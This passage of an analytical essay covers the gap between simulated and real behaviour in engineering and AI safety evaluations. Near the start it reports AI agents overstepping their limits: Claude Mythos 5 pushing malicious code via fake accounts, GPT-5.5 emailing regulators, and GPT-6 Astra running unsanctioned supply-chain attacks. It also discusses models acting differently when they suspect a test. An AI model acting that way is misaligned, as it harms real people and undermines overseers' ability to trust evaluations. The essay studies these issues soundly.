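This makes the "it knew nobody was real" defence much weaker. If a model uses bad reasoning to conclude that nobody is real, and does so even when the people are real, that conclusion doesn't protect anyone outside the test. Anthropic reached a compatible view after reviewing several such incidents. It found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

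Later Claude models behaved better in AISI's tests, but the two organisations disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the possible explanations are that training improved the models or that they were more aware of being in an evaluation. The second explanation has become harder to dismiss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The tests therefore contain few runs in which the model clearly took the situation to be real. They don't show that it would act differently in real use, because considering that it might be in an evaluation is weaker than believing it.

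AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring its evaluations as they run. These changes were necessary, but some also make the evaluations less realistic, because an agent that finds its internet access restricted has another clue that it is being tested.

### What a failure and a clean result establish

When an agent does something harmful in a simulated environment, the agent itself is real, just as the driving software was real in the simulated car. The test therefore shows that this model can respond to this input with this action, but not that the input will ever occur in use, because a simulated environment is not an under-approximation. GPT-5.5's emails to regulators may be weak evidence about real use if agents rarely find documents proving wrongdoing while under a blunt order and with no human to contact.

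A developer may also object that the model would have acted differently if it had believed the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such failures as important evidence of misalignment. This seems right for severe actions, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse while it was targeting real people. Such a failure justifies investigation and precautions, even though it gives no reliable estimate of how often the model would do the same in real use.

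A simulated test that finds no misbehaviour establishes less than one that finds some. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instance. After a later round in April 2026, AISI said its results could not show that models would never undermine safety work in real conditions, because the models might have recognised the evaluation and changed their behaviour, and because the tests covered a limited number of scenarios.

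The first reason can make a large number of runs much less informative. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of misbehaviour under those test conditions is below 1 per cent. But if the model treated 95 per cent of the runs as tests, only about 15 runs provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes a situation is real. A model that misbehaved in 10 per cent of situations it believed were real would have about a one in five chance of getting through those 15 runs without misbehaving. If it recognised every run as a test, the runs would provide no direct evidence about r_real.

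The second reason also applied to the car. Fremont and colleagues varied three numbers in one scenario at one junction, and even within that scenario, a test that passed comfortably in simulation led to a near miss on the track.

### Why simple environments are still useful

Some experiments are possible only in simulation. AISI could not have exposed more software maintainers to Mythos 5 to test whether it attacks when it acknowledges that real people would suffer. With a simulated copy of the incident, the researchers could repeat the situation safely, question the model about it and test other companies' models in it.

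Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. When GPT-5.5's audits drifted off topic, GPT-5.5 was acting as the target, the critic and the judge of the drafts. To find the cause, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave each role in turn to Opus 4.8. The audits returned to the topic only when Opus 4.8 was the critic, which showed that the problem was GPT-5.5's criticism. Nobody could isolate a cause this way from logs of real use, where many things change at once.

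A very simple environment makes causes even easier to find. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to start with the smallest version of a network-defence problem that keeps its essential structure. An attacker with a fixed strategy is unrealistic, but it removes one source of variation while developers look for faults in their own system. Hicks and colleagues also recommend checking the simple version against a realistic one and then adding complexity step by step.

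Unrealistic tests can also be better at exposing problems. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared their revised audits with ordinary ones that used a similar budget for more turns and for backtracking to try other approaches. The most concerning of these ordinary attempts contained worse behaviour than the revised audits but were far less realistic. The researchers suggest spending the budget on more attempts when the aim is to elicit as much misbehaviour as possible, and on realism when there is reason to think that a model games its tests.

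Language models may answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers need many runs to estimate how often a behavior occurs, even when every run starts from the same state.

The strongest argument for a simple environment is that it allows a fair comparison between models, since the same details are left out for all of them. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An omission that affects every model equally can't explain such a difference, but evaluation awareness could, because models differ in how often they recognise a test and in how they respond when they do. One model might attack more because it is more dangerous, or because it is quicker to conclude that the people in the simulation aren't real. Another might attack less because it has noticed that it is being watched.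 Testers who publish attack rates for several models should therefore also publish how often each model suspected a test and how its behaviour differed when it did.

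## Measuring the gap and building systems that keep within it

The error bound for the water tank came from comparing two formulas. Nobody has a formula for how a real road differs from a simulated one, or for how a language model's behaviour changes when it detects signs of a test. Engineers can still measure how far the real system departs from a surrogate, and they can change the real system so that it departs less.

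### Recordings that the model has to explain

*Conformance testing* compares recordings of a real system with a model that allows for error. Suppose a model of a pendulum allows small errors in the motor's torque and in the angle sensor. Engineers swing the real pendulum, record its angle at regular intervals, and check whether the model could have produced the same angles with errors within those limits. If it couldn't, the limits are too tight or the equation is wrong.

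*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes three versions of this test. *Reachset conformance* requires each measurement to lie within the range the model allows at that moment. *Trace conformance* requires a single run of the model to reproduce the whole recording. *Simulation conformance* requires the run to reproduce the internal states as well, such as the pendulum's speed, so engineers have to measure all of those states.

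A recording can pass the reachset test and fail the trace test. Suppose the pendulum hangs at rest, and the model allows one disturbance that shifts it slightly left or right, where it stays for two measurements. The model allows "left" or "right" at each measurement, so the recording "left, right" passes the reachset test. But no single run of the model goes left and then right, so the recording fails the trace test. Reachset conformance is enough for a claim that the pendulum never passes a certain angle, because that claim concerns one moment at a time, but a claim about the order of events needs trace conformance.

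*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for carrying safety properties over to the real system. The definition covers everything the real system could do, but in practice engineers use only the outputs they have measured. The tool that later proves safety must also enclose the reachable states at least as loosely as the tool that fitted the model, because a tighter tool could leave out a recorded output.

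Lützow and colleagues use linear programming to find the smallest limits that explain every recording. Sometimes no limits are large enough. For example, if the model lets nothing disturb the angle directly, the angle must change by exactly the speed times the time step. A recording that shows any other change rules out the model, and engineers have to allow for error elsewhere in it.

*Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes conformance testing on an automated Volkswagen Passat. The car performed eight manoeuvres, including lane changes and a slalom, five times each. A model that treats the car as a bicycle reproduced all 40 recordings within a single set of error limits, such as 4 centimetres for position and 1 degree for heading. But these limits were too loose for a proof, because the set of possible states kept growing when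 a reachability tool combined the errors in the worst way. Hartung and colleagues think this was partly because the sensors and actuators performed worse than expected.

They then asked only for reachset conformance, which allows tighter limits, and fitted each manoeuvre separately. This worked for a gentle lane change and a gentle double lane change, though the reachable sets were still noticeably large. For the other six manoeuvres, they found no model with limits wide enough to explain the recordings but narrow enough for the tool to handle. Manoeuvres with more sideways acceleration tended to need wider limits, so recordings of gentle driving alone would have made the model look better than it was.

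Explaining old recordings doesn't guarantee that the model will explain the next one. Lützow and colleagues prove that, on average over possible sets of recordings,

$$\text{share of new runs explained} \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{d}{n+1}$$

where n is the number of recordings and d is the number of limits the program can adjust. With 500 recordings and five limits, the share is at least 99 per cent. Someone who wants near certainty and not an average gets a weaker figure. With confidence above 99.9999 per cent, the same 500 recordings guarantee that the model explains at least 95 per cent of new runs, and raising that to 98 per cent takes about 1,160 recordings.

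These figures assume that the recordings are independent and come from the same conditions as later use. If engineers design the tests, the guarantee applies to further tests designed the same way, which may not resemble ordinary use.

Products also change during development, and each change could require new recordings. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by testing parts separately. It proves that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A product with five parts and four variants of each has 1,024 possible combinations, but engineers need to analyse only 20 parts. After a design change, they can widen the limits immediately and tighten them again once they have new measurements. However,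 the chances of error add up, so if each of five parts has a 1 per cent chance of leaving its limits, the chance that at least one does may be as high as 5 per cent.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers run a surrogate and the real system from 60 random starts and record the largest distance between them each time. If a 61st run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 58th smallest of the recorded errors is therefore at least 58 in 61, or just over 95 per cent. In general, with k recorded errors and an accepted failure rate α, the bound is the error with rank

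$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer than 19 recorded errors, r is larger than k for a 95 per cent guarantee, so there is no finite bound.

The method works for any surrogate and any distribution of errors, but the runs, including the new one, must be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of their results is equally likely. Independent runs under constant conditions meet this requirement. Runs from before and after a software update usually don't, and neither do ordinary requests combined with those of an attacker who looks for large errors. An AI agent that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test also violates exchangeability, because engineers calculate the bound from its errors in tests and then apply it to real use.

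Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 5 per cent of a car's trips are on ice, the bound could fail on every icy trip and still be correct 95 per cent of the time.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, used conformal prediction to verify neural networks that control simulated machines from images. Verification tools can't handle thousands of pixels, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the image controller using only quantities such as position and speed. They also trained the small networks to avoid steep responses, which make reachable sets hard to enclose. One small network usually imitated the controller poorly, so they used four or ten, each for a different range of starting states.

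A standard tool computed the states the machine could reach under the small networks. In each region, the researchers then compared the image controller with its imitation from 60 random starts and took the 58th smallest error, as in the example above. They enlarged the reachable set by that error in every direction and declared a group of starting states safe if the whole enlarged set ended inside the goal.

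The table shows how much of the truly safe area they verified. For comparison, they applied conformal prediction directly to the image controller, without using small networks.

| Task | Safe area verified with small networks | Safe area verified without them | Share of "safe" verdicts that were right, with small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 79% | 66% | 99.9% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 72% | 47% | 97.9% |
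| Balancing a pole on a cart | 75% | 67% | 100.0% |

The surrogates were worth building because the same number of samples verified less without them. But about 2 per cent of the "safe" verdicts for the hill car were wrong, which a sound proof would not allow. The true rate could be slightly higher, because the researchers counted a small cell of starting states as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all succeeded.

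Their theorem also gives a 95 per cent chance that the enlarged set contains every trajectory from a region, which is more than the conformal step supports. Conformal prediction gives that chance only for one new start chosen at random, so about 5 per cent of the starts in a region could still lead outside the set. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on random samples weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification. The method also requires a laboratory version of the machine with extra sensors, so that researchers know the true position and speed behind each training image.

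### Bounding the gap at untested states

A bound that covers every state needs some assumption about what happens between the tested ones. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, assume that the gap cannot change too quickly. They compare a simple equation with a detailed simulator on a grid of states and control inputs, and train a neural network γ whose output is at least as large as the gap at every grid point. For a state x and input u anywhere in the range, the gap is then at most

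$$\gamma(x,u) + L_1\sqrt{\epsilon_x^2 + \epsilon_u^2} + L_x\epsilon_x + L_u\epsilon_u$$

Here ε_x and ε_u are the largest possible distances from x and u to the nearest grid points. L₁ is the steepest slope of γ, and L_x and L_u are the steepest slopes of the gap itself. The reasoning is that the gap at an untested point can exceed the gap at a nearby tested point by at most the steepest slope times the distance between them.

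In one experiment, a wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with the simple equation drove the simulated robot into an obstacle. When Sangeerth and Jagtap added the gap function to the equation as a disturbance, the resulting controller drove the robot to the target.

Extending the bound to untested states made it much larger. At the grid points, γ was at most 0.11. With the slopes and grid spacing that Sangeerth and Jagtap report, the other three terms add up to about 0.20, so the total bound can be as large as 0.31. By comparison, the robot in the simple equation moves at most 0.3 along each axis in one time step. A finer grid would reduce the extra terms, but collecting the data and training the network already took a day and a half, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

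The guarantee for untested states also depends on L_x and L_u, which the researchers estimated from a finite sample. If a small slippery patch lay between two grid points, the gap there could rise much faster than the estimate, and the bound would be wrong. Both sides of the comparison were also computer models, with the detailed simulators Gazebo and PyBullet standing in for reality. Sangeerth and Jagtap leave real-world systems to future work.

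### When an accurate part gives an inaccurate whole

A surrogate for one part of a system can be accurate by itself and still cause a large error in the whole. Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation*, study surrogates that replace a generator inside a simulated power grid. The generator's current changes the grid's voltage, which then affects the generator. If Δ is the largest deviation that users can accept in the whole simulation, it is enough to keep the error in the generator's current below

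$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \frac{\Delta}{K_{yz}\,\big[\,1 + (1 + K_{yx})\,L_y\,\Phi(T)\,\big]}$$

K_yz measures how strongly the grid's voltage reacts to an error in the current, and K_yx how strongly it reacts to an error in the generator's internal state. L_y measures how strongly the voltage affects the generator's motion. Φ(T) measures how much errors grow over the simulated time T. This growth can be exponential, as in Grönwall's inequality. If K_yz doubles, the acceptable error in the current halves, even though the surrogate is unchanged.

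Ellinas and colleagues tested this with a single generator connected to either a strong or a weak grid. They added almost exactly the same error to the current each time, about 0.02 at its largest. The resulting deviation was 0.0078 with the strong grid and 0.0180 with the weak one, or 2.3 times as large. Someone who tested the current alone would have seen almost no difference. Using an artificial error isolates the effect of the grid but doesn't show how often trained surrogates fail this way.

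The researchers also tested trained neural networks outside the grid. With the same number of trials, a deliberate search found larger errors than random sampling, apparently near the edges of the operating range. Even when the networks closely satisfied the generator's equations at each moment, they could drift from the correct trajectory. The researchers also used conformal prediction to bound errors in the current, but with a small calibration set, the standard method tended to cover fewer than the intended 95 per cent of cases. They consider the networks promising for restricted operating ranges, but not yet as general replacements.

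### Small errors over many steps

Errors can also build up over time when a system is random. Suppose that from any given state, the surrogate and the real system have slightly different chances of moving to each next state. The *total variation* between these distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If it is at most ε, we can imagine running the two systems side by side so that they make the same move with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they have made the same moves, they are in the same state, and the argument applies again. After T steps, they have stayed together with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. An event can happen in one and not the other only if they have separated, so

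$$\big|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{surrogate}}(A)\big| \ \le\ 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T \ \le\ T\varepsilon$$

for any event A over those T steps. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for surrogates whose states only approximately match those of the real system. They also show that it can't be improved in general. For example, if the surrogate never fails and the real system fails with probability ε at each step, the difference after T steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

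Suppose someone proves that a surrogate fails in at most one run in a million, a run has 50 steps, and ε is 0.001. Then Tε is 0.05, so the proof shows only that the real system's failure rate is at most 0.050001, or about 5 per cent. Proving a surrogate failure rate of one in a billion would barely change that bound. For the gap to add no more than one in a million, ε would have to be at most one in 50 million per step.

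This bound grows at most in proportion to T because it depends only on whether the two systems have separated, not on how far apart they are. Grönwall's inequality, by contrast, allows exponential growth. But ε has to hold at every state the system can reach, not just on average, and measuring it takes many trials. Just to confirm that the real system has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of making one particular move that the surrogate rules out, engineers would need about 3,000 trials from each state.

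### How many trials a small failure rate needs

That figure of 3,000 comes from a simple rule. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A claim of at most one failure in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. Running them would take almost six years at one trial a minute, day and night. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

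By the same rule, about 60 trials of the real system without a failure would support a failure rate of 5 per cent or less. This is the same bound that the one-in-a-million proof in the example above supported after allowing for the gap. The trials give 95 per cent confidence in the bound, while the proof makes it certain if ε is right. Even so, a modest amount of testing can support as low a failure rate for the real system as a very strong proof about a surrogate.

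Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain why counting trials can mislead developers of self-driving cars. Trials show how often a car will fail on the road only if testers choose situations as often as they occur there. Many testers deliberately choose dangerous situations instead, which can be a good way to find faults but doesn't give the failure rate on the road. Fixing more faults doesn't always make a car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years, on average.

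The failure rate must also stay constant, so a software update can make earlier trials less relevant. Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials needed by using other evidence, but the result then depends on how well the developer has described that evidence.

Simulation can supply millions of trials quickly, but it brings back the kind of gap that Fremont and colleagues found on the test track. Zhao and colleagues say there is still no rigorous way to turn a simulator's fidelity into a figure for risk.

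### Deploying the model that people verified

The gap between a surrogate and a neural network disappears if people use the surrogate instead of the network. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, replaces the network with a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ball is to the left of the paddle, that leads to an action. Each path through the tree is a short list of conditions, which a solver can check.

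VIPER starts with a neural network that already performs the task well. It trains a decision tree to imitate the network, runs the tree on the task, and records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached. It then trains a new tree on the enlarged set of examples and repeats the process. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a bad move would do a lot of harm. In Pong, for instance, the choice of move matters more when the ball is about to reach the paddle than when it is far away.

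The researchers proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. The trees scored as well as the networks they imitated. Geng and colleagues had to allow for every difference between their small networks and the image controller. With VIPER, differences between the tree and the network it imitated can affect the tree's performance but not the proof, because the tree is the controller.

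This approach works only if the task is simple enough for a tree of manageable size. The trees also received positions and speeds as numbers. If a camera supplied those numbers, the proof would not cover errors in the camera's measurements. The proof also assumes that the equations for the ball or the pole are right.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 for a similar policy in high-stakes decisions about people, such as bail and medical treatment. Many organisations use a complex model and add a simpler explanation of it. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always agreed with the complex model, nobody would need the complex model. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and people who see only the explanation can't tell which one. She therefore recommends using a model that people can understand directly.

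Rudin argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of previous arrests. If many different models fit such data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. One of Rudin's examples is a rule that predicts a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or have more than three previous offences. This rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use and whose formula is secret.

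Finding a good simple model can take more computing time and expertise than training a complex one. Rudin's argument is also strongest for tables of data, and nobody has found a short set of rules that can do what a large language model does. Being able to read a simple model also doesn't make its predictions right. The rule about arrests, for example, predicts who will be arrested, not who will commit a crime.

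### Rounding the inputs and restricting the conditions

Sometimes a small change to the product is enough to make an existing proof apply. For example, a manufacturer could put the rounding step from Bak and Tran's proof in front of the deployed collision-avoidance networks and leave the networks themselves unchanged.

Rounding makes the system less responsive within each cell and can make its advice change suddenly at the border between two cells. Finer rounding reduces these effects, but halving the rounding step for five quantities creates 32 times as many cells to check. Bak and Tran therefore recommend the approach only for networks with few inputs. The proof also still relies on its other idealised assumptions.

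Restricting the operating conditions can also help, as it did when Bak and Tran limited the drone's speed. Schön, Haesaert and Soudjani (2025), in *Formal Control for Uncertain Systems via Contract-Based Probabilistic Surrogates*, use a separate surrogate for each kind of situation and call the states a surrogate covers its *region of validity*. In their example of two cars interacting on a road, the full model has nine variables and the surrogate keeps only four, the speed of each car and its position along the road.

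The surrogate omits the other car's direction of travel, which affects its progress along the road. Schön and colleagues therefore add an imaginary adversary that can choose any direction within the permitted range at each step. A simple surrogate can be more accurate when the conditions are narrower. If the car's direction stays within 10 degrees of the road, its forward speed is at least 98 per cent of its total speed, so the adversary has little influence. If the range is 60 degrees, the forward speed can be as low as half the total, and the controller has to be much more cautious.

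The drawback is that the car may not use this controller outside those conditions. The proof also assumes that another part of the system correctly identifies which situation the car is in, and that the car perceives its surroundings perfectly.

People can restrict an AI agent in a similar way. If a company lets an agent read an account but not make payments, the claim that the agent won't send money from that account depends on the access controls rather than on the agent's behaviour in tests. The agent can do less, though, and the company has to trust that the access controls have no gaps.

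### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets an unverified controller run as long as a verified one could still take over safely. The unverified controller might be a neural network that drives a car well but is too complex to analyse. The verified backup is simple, and for a car it might only brake. A switch gives control to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident.

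Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over at 42 metres, or slightly earlier if the main controller could be accelerating. Engineers have to verify only the switch and the backup. However, the backup will sometimes brake when the main controller would have avoided the obstacle. The method also needs a safe fallback, and some systems, such as aircraft, can't simply stop.

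The 40 metres depend on the road. On ice, the same brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 100 metres to stop. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks for this kind of mismatch between a model and the real system. It starts from a verified model and derives a formula that relates each measurement to the one before it. While the system runs, a monitor checks whether the two latest measurements satisfy the formula. If they don't, the system has behaved in a way the model doesn't allow, and the monitor triggers a fallback.

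For the car, the verified model might require the speed to fall by at least 0.5 metres per second in each tenth of a second of braking. On ice the speed would fall by only 0.2, and the monitor would detect the problem at the next measurement. ModelPlex derives the formula by proof, so as long as the measurements pass the check, the safety proof for the model also applies to what the real system has done so far. The check is simple arithmetic, but someone first has to build and verify the model, and the sensors have to be accurate to within known limits.

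A monitor can detect a broken assumption only once it affects the measurements. In this example, the monitor can detect the ice only when the car brakes, 42 metres from the obstacle, and the car would still hit it at about 15 metres per second. The proof doesn't cover the fallback in this case, because it assumes stronger braking than ice allows. Engineers could design the fallback for icy roads from the start, but it would then have to take control 102 metres before every obstacle, even on dry roads.

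An AI agent that works with email and files has no equation of motion to check. Developers can still monitor narrower assumptions, for example that no payment exceeds a set amount, and have the agent wait for a person's approval when an assumption fails. Waiting is a safe fallback for most office tasks, but it may not be if the agent is defending a network against an attack in progress.

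## Whether being checkable is a good reason to choose a model

In all three settings, people accept a less accurate model so that they can check it. The argument for doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim about cases nobody has tested needs a proof or an exhaustive check.
2. Only simplified models allow a proof or an exhaustive check.
3. People can bound the gap between a simplified model and the real system, or cover it with cautious assumptions.
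4. So they should choose a checkable model first and then bound the gap.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) applies this reasoning to AI in general. It proposes systems with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can be a network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect. The paper notes that a more abstract world model may be easier to verify against but predict less accurately.

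### Claims about untested cases

Testers can show that an AI system is dangerous by finding one harmful response, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't show that a system is safe. For example, people evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a hidden trigger in a network and use cryptographic techniques to make it extremely hard to find.

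Random trials support claims about untested cases, provided that those cases come from the same source as the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this. They say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. But they worry that conditions change. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

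Testers can also combine measurements. If two detectors each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss the same attack one time in a million. This result depends heavily on independence. If 1% of each detector's misses have a cause that also makes the other fail, such as an unusual language, both miss about one attack in 91,000, which is eleven times as often.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The improvement is good evidence for having a theory but not for requiring proof of safety, since bridge engineers calculate with simplified models, test their materials, and make the bridge stronger than the calculation requires.

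The first premise is therefore right about claims that something never happens, and about claims that must hold even when an opponent chooses the case. But an operator who needs only a failure rate under stable conditions can estimate it by sampling.

### Proofs about accurate models

Researchers have also proved properties of systems without simplifying them first. In 2009, they proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, meet their specification. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter designed to carry a crew.

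Even the water tank could be verified without a surrogate. The level rises at the rate 1.5 − √x, which is never more than 1.5, so it takes at least 0.66 units of time to get from 0.01 to 1. Above 1, the rate is never more than 0.5, so the level rises by at most 0.67 in the remaining 1.34 units. It therefore can't exceed 1.67, let alone reach 2, in the first two units of time.

This proof also relies on a simplification, replacing the curve with two constant rates, but that is a step in proving something about the original equation, so nobody has to bound its error separately. The method of Abate and colleagues is useful because it works automatically, even on equations with no obvious shortcut. People who want a proof usually have to simplify somewhere, but they can sometimes do it inside the proof and keep the accurate model.

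### Limits of labour and limits of computation

Some accurate models are hard to verify because writing the proof takes too much work. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) reports that researchers had verified small operating systems and compilers by then. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

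AI has greatly reduced this labour. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At the pace of the seL4 proof, 17 million lines would take 1,700 person-years, though the comparison is rough because the two proofs use different languages. People who chose a simple model only because nobody had time to write a proof about a better one should now reconsider.

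Other limits come from computation, and extra labour doesn't remove them. Turing's theorem applies to all programs, including AI systems, so no AI can settle every reachability question. Some true safety claims also have no proof. Suppose a program searches the consequences of the standard axioms of mathematics for a contradiction, and opens a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut forever. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that nobody can use such axioms to prove their own consistency, so nobody can prove from them that the valve stays shut.

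Nobody would build that valve, and engineers can avoid many undecidable problems by designing a system with its proof in mind. Proof length is a more practical limit. Most complexity theorists believe that for some ReLU networks, even the shortest proof that no input causes a bad output is far too long to write down. If they are right, AI can't remove this limit, because it can find a short proof only where one exists.

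Ammann hopes to avoid part of this problem with certificates, such as the barrier certificate that PRoTECT found for the enzyme model. An AI can search for a certificate, which can take a long time, and a small trusted program then checks the result. This works only for systems that have a certificate of manageable size.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of AI models "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is a strong objection to proving things about a language model directly, but a weaker one to the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues, because their verifier can check a proposed action, such as a schedule for a power grid, without analysing the network that produced it.

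AI-written proofs also make the statement of a theorem more important. To rely on a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician has to trust Lean's checker and confirm that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis. That statement is short, and its meaning has been settled for more than a century. But a safety theorem about a power grid has to include a model of the grid, which could run to thousands of lines. One false line could make the theorem irrelevant to the real grid, even if every step of the proof is correct. If two lines contradict each other, the model implies every claim, including that the grid is safe. Ammann expects that as proofs grow, trust in them will depend increasingly on their specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit these.

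### The moon and the missile warning

In 1960, an American early-warning system reported a massive missile attack after detecting the rising moon, as Ladkin (1996) recalls in *Limiting Program Verification*. Smith says that proving the program correct wouldn't have prevented such an error. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and the people who wrote this specification hadn't thought about the moon.

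Smith distinguishes the program, the model of the world behind its specification, and the world itself. Mathematicians can prove things about how the program relates to the model because both are formal, but they have no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. Every model leaves things out, and a computer that launches a missile acts on the whole world, including what the model omits.

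Fetzer (1988) objects in *Program Verification*, on different grounds, that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process. It depends on chips and electricity, and no deduction can guarantee how those will behave. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

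Fetzer's conclusion is true, but the evidence can still be very strong. Manufacturers can measure how often a chip makes errors and add circuits that correct most of them. Engineers can also include some of the computer's behaviour in the proof, as Murray did with rounding. When Fetzer's article appeared, computer scientists replied that they had never promised absolute certainty, and that a proof still rules out a large class of mistakes.

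Smith's objection is harder to answer, because nobody can measure how often a model omits something its authors haven't thought of. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson agrees with Smith in a column that egdaylight quotes on a computing blog. She writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, most of these accidents could have happened even with a perfectly verified program.

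Hatfield-Dodds applies the same reasoning to guaranteed safe AI. If a proof is based on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. That might have helped in 1960, since someone listing everything that reflects radar could have thought of the moon. But a proof can show whether a complicated controller handles all the listed threats, which the list alone can't do.

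Ammann points out that someone who receives a proof from another company, even a good proof about a good model, needs a reason to believe that it describes the system the company actually runs. For example, a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could help, but then the customer has to trust the hardware.

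### What cautious assumptions cost

Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should be an over-approximation where feasible, to guard against inaccuracy. They also suggest modelling people by *nondeterminism*. The model lists what a person might do without giving probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe whatever the person does.

A proof can be useless if its model allows for every move a pedestrian might make. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs two seconds to stop. A pedestrian who may run in any direction at 3 metres per second can cover 6 metres in that time, so the car can't safely approach anyone standing less than about 6 metres from its path. On most streets, the pavement is closer than that. To get a proof that allows normal driving, engineers have to assume that people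 on the pavement stay there, so the proof doesn't cover a child who runs into the road.

The dispute over DNA synthesis machines raises the same difficulty. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring a formal proof that the DNA these machines make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Predicting illness from a DNA sequence by simulating the body is far beyond current methods. In 2022, researchers reported simulating 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

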